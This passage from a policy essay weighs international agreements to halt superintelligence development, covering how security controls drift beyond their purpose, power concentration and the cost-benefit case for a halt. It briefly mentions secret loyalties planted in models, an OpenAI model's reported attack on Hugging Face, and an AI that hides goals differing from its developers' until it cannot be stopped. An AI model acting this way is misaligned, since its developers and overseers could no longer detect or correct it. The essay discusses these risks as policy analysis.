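Sharing chips would also give more countries the means to break the agreement. At 40% of full speed, the country's 100,000 chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in about a month. If its government expelled the inspectors, the country could pass MIRI's limit before other governments had agreed on a response.

The nuclear record gives some support to this worry. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs. Some may have sought help because they already wanted weapons, so the link does not prove that the help caused the programs.

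Sastry and colleagues suggest that policymakers might prefer, other things being equal, to keep compute in countries with strong governments that can prevent misuse and diversion. That would favor Norway over Niger, although Niger has much greater need. MIRI's agreement also works against wide distribution, because its technical body could require members to gather their chips into fewer sites.

Other benefits, such as a grant for clinics or a system for reading X-rays, carry less risk because they don't give a country the hardware for a forbidden training run. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing AI technology could encourage a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. But they think a credible promise to share the profits could make racing less attractive.

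A mixed offer could reduce the conflict between safety and independence. The country could keep 1,000 of its chips at home for essential services and use the other 99,000 abroad. The domestic chips could still provide about 1,350 tokens a day per citizen, but they would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. That would give inspectors more time to respond, so an agreement could require several governments to consent before anyone disabled the domestic chips.

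### Compensation and a share in decisions

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. They mean actual benefits, not just the chance to buy the technology. They treat a right to help decide how a technology is governed as a separate matter, though they think people probably have that right too.

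Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if people need a technology to secure basic human rights such as health or adequate food, others may have a duty to provide it. They acknowledge that people's claim to the technology weakens as their basic needs are met. A country's claim to a say in decisions doesn't weaken in the same way. Chile is much richer than Malawi, but both would have to obey the limits on training and could face sanctions for breaking them.

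Benefits can compensate a country for lost revenue or the cost of inspections, but they do not give it a say over whether the 16-chip limit should fall to eight, who should face sanctions or what evidence would justify ending the halt. They can even weaken a vote it already has, because a government that depends on a supplier's compute may hesitate to vote against that supplier. Dennis and colleagues likewise warn that powerful countries could use benefit-sharing to coerce weaker ones.

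The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent than the NPT for combining benefits with a share in decisions. India and China stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the transition. Developing countries received extra time to comply and half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. A vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers needs a two-thirds majority overall and majorities among both developing and developed countries, so developing countries can block a change that richer members support.

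Ozone protection was easier in some ways because companies could replace the banned chemicals, while there is no obvious substitute for the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Even so, a revised version of MIRI's agreement could keep its 30-day emergency changes to the compute limits but require majorities among both compute-rich and compute-poor members to extend them, to suspend a country's benefits, or to end the halt. The United States and China would then have to accept that other countries could block some of their decisions.

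## Whether security controls stay within their first purpose

Even an agreement with fair voting could go wrong if governments later used its inspectors, chip registers and licenses for other purposes. Civil-liberties critics expect this to happen, while supporters of a halt point to arms inspections that kept to their original purpose. Both sides can cite real cases. The table compares five controls on the same four questions.

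| Control | First purpose | Later use | Who could challenge it | Withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export rules | Protect American intelligence gathering | Licenses for academic publication; pressure to give police access | Publishers, in open court | Mostly, in 2000 |
| Chemical weapons law | Carry out a disarmament treaty | Prosecution of a local poisoning | Factory owners and defendants, in court | No, but the Supreme Court narrowed it |
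| Bank identity checks and reports | Criminal, tax and regulatory investigations | Counterterrorism and border policing | Banks; customers seldom know of a report | No |
| AI chip controls | Limit Chinese military use and surveillance | Trade bargaining and revenue | Exporters, with little court review | Partly, in return for payment |
| U.S.-Soviet missile inspections | Check limits on missiles | None of note | The two governments | Ended with the treaties |

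### Encryption export controls

Until 1996 the U.S. State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so anyone who sent it abroad needed an arms-export license. The department wanted to keep foreign governments from using codes that American intelligence agencies could not break. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption method he had written. Officials told him he needed a license because foreigners could read what he published, and at first they required one even for the paper explaining the method.

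The rules also weakened ordinary products, because software companies could generally export only 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one by trial and error in eight days. Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved the controls to the Commerce Department. It then used these rules, originally aimed at foreign armies, to support domestic policing. It offered to let companies export stronger 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys, much as the Clipper chip would have done.

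Bernstein sued in 1995 with EFF's help. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or prompt court review. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, before the court could rule. Pressure from industry and the spread of foreign encryption products probably influenced that decision as much as the lawsuit did.

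Bernstein had waited about eight years, and some of the damage from the export controls lasted longer. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers to use the old export-grade keys because the software still supported them.

Scher and colleagues' precedents for restricting AI research include the encryption rules and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. These precedents show that a government can restrict research, but the encryption rules are also one of the clearest American examples of such a restriction spreading beyond its first purpose.

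### The chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit factories. The US Congress implemented it through a 1998 law with unusually careful inspection rules. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine visit, they need an administrative warrant, for which they must show a judge that they chose the site by neutral criteria. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

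An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency may not, so a treaty inspection can't also be used to search for pollution or safety violations. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which protects American secrets but somewhat weakens the treaty. The strictest warrant rule remains largely untested because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

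The criminal part of the law was much looser, covering almost any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person had it for a peaceful purpose. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. In 2006 and 2007 she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

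In *Bond v. United States* (2014), seven years after Bond's arrest, all nine justices rejected her conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault, and the other three thought it did cover her conduct but was unconstitutional.

MIRI's agreement could create the same problem, because every member would have to punish forbidden research and training. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and should not cover programs such as spellcheckers. Under the agreement, unauthorized training above its limits would also count as an attempt to build superintelligence. For an older model, the limit on further training is 10²³ operations. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to stay unmonitored, could pass that limit in about ten weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

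Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a national law combined that crime with the agreement's presumption about intent, a graduate student who trained an old model for too long could face a charge meant for people who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

### Bank identity checks

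Alexander cites banks' checks on their customers as evidence that the public can live with rules like Plan A's, but the history of those checks is less reassuring. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions for use in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. In the 1990s banks also had to start reporting suspicious transactions, without telling the customer. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required them to verify the identity of everyone who opened an account. In 2008 bank reports helped expose payments by New York's governor, Eliot Spitzer, to a prostitution ring. He resigned, but prosecutors never charged him.

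Some of the expansion came from inflation, without any decision by officials. The threshold for reporting cash transactions has been $10,000 since the early 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $75,000, so banks report transactions that are much smaller in real terms than they once did. Officials can also lower the threshold. In March 2025 the Treasury set it at $200 for check cashers and money-transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, although judges blocked the order for some of those businesses.

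Customers have few ways to object to bank reporting, and they can't contest a report they don't know about. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a customer's records at a bank, and Congress restored only some protection two years later. But the original purpose of the reporting was so broad that most later uses fell within it. Bank reporting is therefore better evidence that vague purposes are risky than that officials' promises are unreliable.

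MIRI's 16-chip limit could widen in scope, like the cash threshold. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, computing power equal to 16 H100s would cost about $500,000 in 2025 but about $14,000 ten years later, and the limit would start to affect hobbyists and small offices. MIRI's ban on research into better chips would slow the fall in price, but Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight chips.

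### AI chip controls

When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it said it wanted to keep the chips from China's military, weapons programs and surveillance system. A year later it extended the licensing rules to more than 40 other countries to prevent resale. The short-lived Diffusion Rule would have gone further. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made weak enough to comply with the earlier rules.

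The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that compute controls began as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI and became a way to contain China. That may be a fair account of how thinking in Washington changed, but the 2022 rules named China from the start. The H20 restriction widened the controls considerably by extending them to a chip useful mainly for inference, but their target stayed the same.

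The purpose changed more clearly in the summer of 2025, when officials began using licenses they had justified on security grounds to obtain minerals and money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China.

Before the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case, under several conditions. The seller must show that American buyers have enough supply, and its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The chips must also be tested in a laboratory in the United States. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, they enter the country for the test, and the government collects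 a 25% tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the tariff is legally a tax on imports.

Alexander adds that chipmakers must certify the physical security of their customers' customers to prevent chip theft. That condition, the performance tests and the identity checks all serve a security purpose. The tariff does not, because a payment by Nvidia doesn't make a chip any less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

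Exporters have little recourse against licensing decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, and a company that will need more licenses has a strong reason not to sue.

Here the government loosened a control for trade and revenue, whereas critics usually fear that controls will tighten. A government enforcing a halt might similarly overlook a violation in return for a trade concession. The agreement would then no longer protect anyone from superintelligence, even with inspectors still in place.

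### Missile inspections and the Iraq commission

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could not enter the vehicles or the plant. Inspectors needed the x-rays at Votkinsk because the plant still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled a banned one.

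The INF inspections ended in 2001, after the 13 years specified in the treaty. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, but under START I, a separate treaty that both governments had approved. START I also provided for hundreds of site visits in its first few years and for sharing missile-test data. Neither treaty expanded into general supervision of industry. Inspectors looked for large objects, and each government could respond to an abuse by restricting visits to its own sites.

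MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites START I as a model for gathering chips in declared sites and the INF Treaty as a model for monitoring chip factories. Both are good models for counting hardware but weaker ones for checking what chips compute, because the missile inspectors never had to examine anything belonging to the public. The threat of retaliation would also restrain the United States and China only in their dealings with each other, since a country like Kenya could not make a comparable threat against either.

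MIRI's precedent for research restrictions is the American "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Some of the systems MIRI draws on for its inspection rules stayed narrow, but these secrecy laws reached private citizens.

International inspections have also reportedly been used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM, as a precedent for using force. But American newspapers reported in early 1999 that U.S. intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. National governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, but the commission that the Security Council created to replace it that December employed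 its staff directly.

MIRI's agreement would repeat the arrangement that the Security Council abandoned. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments for use in verification that draws on their intelligence agencies.

### What the cases can and can't prove

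These cases can't show how often controls spread, because they aren't a random sample. People remember a control when it leads to a lawsuit or a scandal, and few think about the two federal inspectors stationed at each American nuclear power plant. But some abuses may never come to light. Scher and colleagues likewise caution that their own precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work.

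Most of the cases are also American, but half of the initial agreement would operate in China. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a warrant requirement would protect people much less there than in the United States.

The 1998 chemical weapons law is the most useful comparison because Congress wrote its inspection rules and criminal penalties together, to carry out the same treaty. The inspections, which involved warrants and limits on who could take part, stayed focused on chemicals, while prosecutors applied a broadly worded criminal provision to a dispute between former friends. One example can't prove that the wording made the difference, but it suggests that lawmakers should write penalties at least as carefully as inspection rules.

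Open courts helped in both *Bond* and the encryption case, but they took seven or eight years, which would be longer than the useful life of most AI chips. The INF Treaty's fixed term for inspections was even longer, at 13 years, but the inspections then ended without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

### Which safeguards the two plans contain

| Safeguard | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
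| Warrants | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| Narrow definitions | Broad definition of AI; technical body can revise limits, subject to veto | Governments negotiate which methods to ban |
| Expiry date | None; review every three years | A target of about 2040 |
| Open courts | Disputes between members go to the Executive Council | National courts as a "backstop" |
| Independent inspectors | Both governments approve the team for a challenge inspection | Auditors from the rival power |
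| Public records | Model test details secret by default | Training records open to the public |

MIRI's agreement protects governments better than it protects people. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and inspectors could share only information relevant to the agreement. But the inspection cap would not apply to the continuous monitoring of declared data centers, and a company or researcher would have no right under the agreement to contest a search.

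Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 chemical weapons law as a precedent for regulating private companies, but they don't adopt its warrant rules. Under their proposal, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, which would usually give American officials time to ask a judge for a warrant. American courts allow some inspections of closely regulated businesses without one, so warrants would be guaranteed only if Congress required them by law.

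The Executive Council would rule on violations by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. MIRI models its dispute settlement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages countries to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing an intelligence-sharing rule that forbids passing information to third parties without permission, and they note that third parties could include oversight bodies. A judge or legislator investigating an abuse might therefore never see the evidence.

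The rules on military force are more precise. A country that attacked a data center would have to publish its reasons for the attack and the conditions for ending it, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate, but here too, either great power could block a finding against itself.

Plan A would better preserve court oversight. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it would create no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while other countries verified the results, so American courts could still review American regulators' actions. Public training records would also help outsiders notice misuse of the rules.

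However, the scenario itself extends monitoring well beyond chips. Astral Codex Ten describes governments confining AI-assisted economic growth to special zones, heavily monitored by all parties, to prevent a new arms race and stop people from turning medical technology into weapons. This would be an announced policy, not a secret misuse. But governments that had begun by checking data centers would end up supervising the fastest-growing part of the economy, and they might find that hard to give up.

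A Plan A co-author at the AI Futures Project accepted that the United States and China could start with the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version. That possibility is a good reason to write limits into law before the monitoring begins.

Engineers could make some of those limits harder to change. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the monitor and the monitored party both sign a description of what the monitoring may cover. An open-source AI model, running inside a sealed area of a chip, would examine only what falls within that description. Both parties would have to sign again to change the scope.

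Requiring both parties to sign would prevent either from secretly widening the monitoring alone, as long as the chip's security held. It would not help if both agreed to widen it, or if a government forced a company to sign. The users whose messages the system examined would not get to sign. A halt agreement that used such a system could require an independent court to sign too, so that two governments could not expand the monitoring on their own.

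## What would happen without a halt

Even a halt with strong legal limits would reduce people's freedom somewhat. Its defenders reply that a race to superintelligence would reduce it more, because the winner could watch and control everyone else. Many critics picture a calmer future in which AI spreads gradually and existing institutions adapt.

### How a race could concentrate power

Zvi summarizes three alternatives that the AI Futures Project compares with Plan A, none of which includes a deal with China. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to buy time. In Plan C, the leading American developers use up their lead by moving more carefully, and in Plan D, everyone races. A Plan A co-author was referring to all three when they told 1a3orn that the alternatives would bring more surveillance.

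In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander describes the default outcome as one company winning AI much as Google won search, but also collecting the income that now goes to the world's workers. The company then merges with its government, is seized by it, or overthrows it. Ordinary people have little say in any of these cases.

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* explains how this could happen. Large projects currently need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can refuse orders or tell a journalist what they have seen. A leader with enough capable AI systems would need far fewer people, so they would have fewer people to persuade.

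Without a halt, a coup could take several forms. A government might train military AI to obey the president instead of the law. A developer might give its models a secret loyalty that later models inherit and that outsiders, with weaker AI, can't detect. A country with a large lead in hacking might take over another country's military systems. Power could also shift without force. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content.

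Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adds that someone with privileged access to the AI used in government and policing could carry out mass surveillance and targeted repression. That person would already have the access that critics fear Plan A's network taps would provide.

The evidence for this is plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, since nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, although a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power elsewhere. She adds that power might stay dispersed if AI progress does not accelerate sharply, if competition keeps good models available to everyone, or if AI makes governments more transparent.

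A halt would mainly help prevent one developer from gaining a runaway lead. It would do less to limit police surveillance or obedient military robots, which don't require superintelligence. Plan A would also leave one of Hadshar's mechanisms in place, because if only 8% of Americans had paid jobs, their government would hardly depend on their work and most of them would depend on its payments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules for legitimate uses of AI, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to AI capabilities. Governments could adopt all of these without a halt.

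Critics can't assume that people would keep their present freedoms without a halt. Even 1a3orn thinks governments will probably ban open-weight models before a rapid acceleration of AI ends, though 1a3orn sees that as a reason to fight the ban rather than accept it. Even if Plan A isn't adopted, people might lose some of the freedoms it would restrict, and they wouldn't get the published algorithms it offers in exchange.

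### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare for harm from AI instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of people's hands. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's agreement would do the first two. A treaty that legislatures had debated and approved would largely avoid the third, unlike the Commerce Department's secret letter about Fable.

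The critics' main objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas the basic methods of AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers could travel. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the whole system, and a society that had relied on it would be badly prepared.

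This argument is strongest against restricting already-trained models. It is weaker against limiting the largest training runs, because those runs still need thousands of chips from a few suppliers. But MIRI proposes restricting research because of the same danger of cheaper training, and this is the kind of escalation Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and tested software automatically. Governments didn't ration computers. Anyone, including attackers, could download some of the testing tools, which found flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds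 able to take major websites offline. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This makes restrictions appealing, but it is also a problem for their own proposal, which depends on the kind of government competence they say is missing.

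Their essay is mainly about people misusing AI. Better-protected hospitals would help against criminals with a capable model, but might not stop a superintelligence with goals of its own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to extend the case for resilience to that danger in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that defenders would have powerful AI too. He suggests that in an engineered pandemic, cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defenses each case would lead to at most about one more.

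Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and the calculation assumes that people install the equipment and that the three effects multiply. He expects only enough resistance to discourage an attack, not a painless victory. He prefers to "armor the sheep", or strengthen potential victims' defenses, rather than hunt down every threat, because a hostile AI could take over a system of universal surveillance.

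Buterin favors delay as well as resilience. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow it down. His main worry about such a treaty is that militaries would get exemptions. Defensive work would be useful with or without a halt, although Zvi doubts it would be enough against superintelligence.

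### Learning by trial and error

Krier, who fears that Plan A would give governments tools for repression, also objects to planning so far ahead. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he thinks societies do best by muddling through, except with a few risks such as biological weapons. He argues that researchers learn how AI works by building it, and that they would know much less about safety today if developers had stopped at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

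The AI Futures Project agrees with Krier about GPT-2, which is why Plan A would keep raising its limit on AI until systems matched top human experts. It says the plan would give researchers and governments ten more years of trial and error, while a race might allow a few months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly expects change to outpace institutions that rely on slow experiment and debate. Krier's point is therefore stronger against MIRI's agreement, which sets a much lower limit.

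Trial and error also requires people to notice their errors and survive them. OpenAI could learn from its model's attack on Hugging Face because the attack came to light and did limited damage. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a more capable system might realize its goals differed from its developers' and hide this until they could no longer stop it. Nobody knows whether future systems will do that, but if they do, Krier's method would fail where failure would do the most harm.

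### Different assumptions about speed

Responding to Plan A in a passage Zvi quotes, Buterin observed that the plan's supporters and critics assume very different speeds of AI progress. Supporters expect superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make a huge effort to stop it. Many critics call the plan naive and a threat to freedom but seem untroubled by the power superintelligence would give its owners. Buterin thinks the critics' position makes sense if AI is a normal technology and "zero sense" if superintelligence is possible by 2030. He doesn't know which is true.

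The evidence available in late 2026 doesn't settle what would happen without a halt. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. But in their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Rapid automation at AI companies is compatible with these economic figures, because those companies can automate their own work long before hospitals or law firms reorganize theirs.

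Speed explains only part of the dispute. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he saw an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He also worries about AI companies becoming too powerful. Yet he opposes ambitious regulation for now because early rules could lock in the wrong institutions and damage open-source AI, which might spread power more widely. He favors measures that would help in most futures, such as transparency and whistleblower protection. Krier thinks people's reactions depend mostly on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments.

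Buterin proposes that people who doubt rapid AI progress and people who fear it agree in advance on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown or pause. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and an incident involving killer drones. Both groups could accept the agreement because the doubters expect none of these events and the others expect that some will happen. If enough of them occurred within a set period, a slowdown would have more legitimacy.

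Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines. A trigger such as 25% unemployment might also come too late if companies automate AI research before other work, because a dangerous acceleration would already have begun. Measuring how much AI research runs without human help would give earlier warning, though companies would have to report it honestly.

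Alexander expects something similar to happen without a formal agreement. He doesn't think governments would adopt Plan A until the danger was much clearer, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and he recommends easy, reversible steps until then. His approach would be simpler to start than Buterin's, but it leaves governments to decide when the evidence is strong enough.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of progress. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would arrive without a halt, *r* the amount by which a halt would cut the chance of disaster in that case, and *H* the harm a disaster would do. A halt is worth its cost *C* if:

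*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and a halt would do 4 but lower the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points (*r* = 0.2). The break-even value of *p* is then 4 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 20%. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about the halt. One who puts the chance of superintelligence at 90% would expect the halt to prevent 18 units of harm, more than four times what it causes, while one who puts it at 5% would expect it to prevent only 1 unit and would reject it.

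These numbers are only illustrative, and the result changes a great deal with the other two assumptions:

| Cut in the chance of disaster | Break-even *p* if the cost is 2 | If the cost is 4 | If the cost is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | 80% | Never worth it |
| 10 points | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 points | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 40 points | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. If the chance under current conditions is 50%, Plan A cuts the risk by 35 percentage points, and the break-even chance at a cost of 4 is about 11%.

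But the project estimates a 48% chance that the agreement fails within ten years. If failure would wipe out the benefit, and Kokotajlo's 15% doesn't already account for that possibility, the average cut in risk falls to about 18 points and the break-even chance rises to 22%. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a collapse could leave the world worse off, because the stockpiled computing power could speed up a later race. If a collapse raised the risk by 10 points instead, the break-even chance would be about 30%.

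In the model, waiting can also make a halt less effective. Suppose *p* is now 10%, so a halt would be worth only 2 units, and Buterin's triggers later raise it to 60%. A halt would then be worth 12 units, against downsides of 4. But if chips and better algorithms had spread so widely that a halt could cut the risk by only 5 points, it would be worth just 3. Governments would have better evidence, but a halt would no longer be worth its downsides. Registering chips early could keep a halt possible without committing anyone to it.

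### What the calculation leaves out

AlgorithmWatch would object to this exercise because it rejects trading basic rights against personal guesses about the future. In the first example, a 90% chance of superintelligence would justify any halt that did less than 18 units of harm, even one that let officials read everyone's private conversations. Governments could partly meet this objection by ruling out such measures first and comparing only the remaining plans. But they would still need to estimate the danger, because a decision to let the race continue also depends on a guess.

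The model also attributes all the liberty lost under a halt to the halt itself. If governments would ban open models and monitor chatbots anyway, only the additional loss should count. For example, if 3 of the 4 units would be lost without a halt, the net loss is 1 and the break-even chance falls from 20% to 5%. But defenders of a halt can't also subtract the liberty lost to a dictatorship made possible by superintelligence, because the harm *H* already includes it.

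A single figure for the losses from a halt also hides which countries bear them. Suppose the United States loses 2 units from a halt and Kenya loses 6, measured relative to each country's size, while each gains 5 from the lower risk. The United States comes out 3 ahead and Kenya 1 behind. Payments could make up Kenya's net loss without giving it a say in the decision. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. These countries would have no more say in a race, because companies in the United States and China would expose Kenyans to the same danger without asking them.
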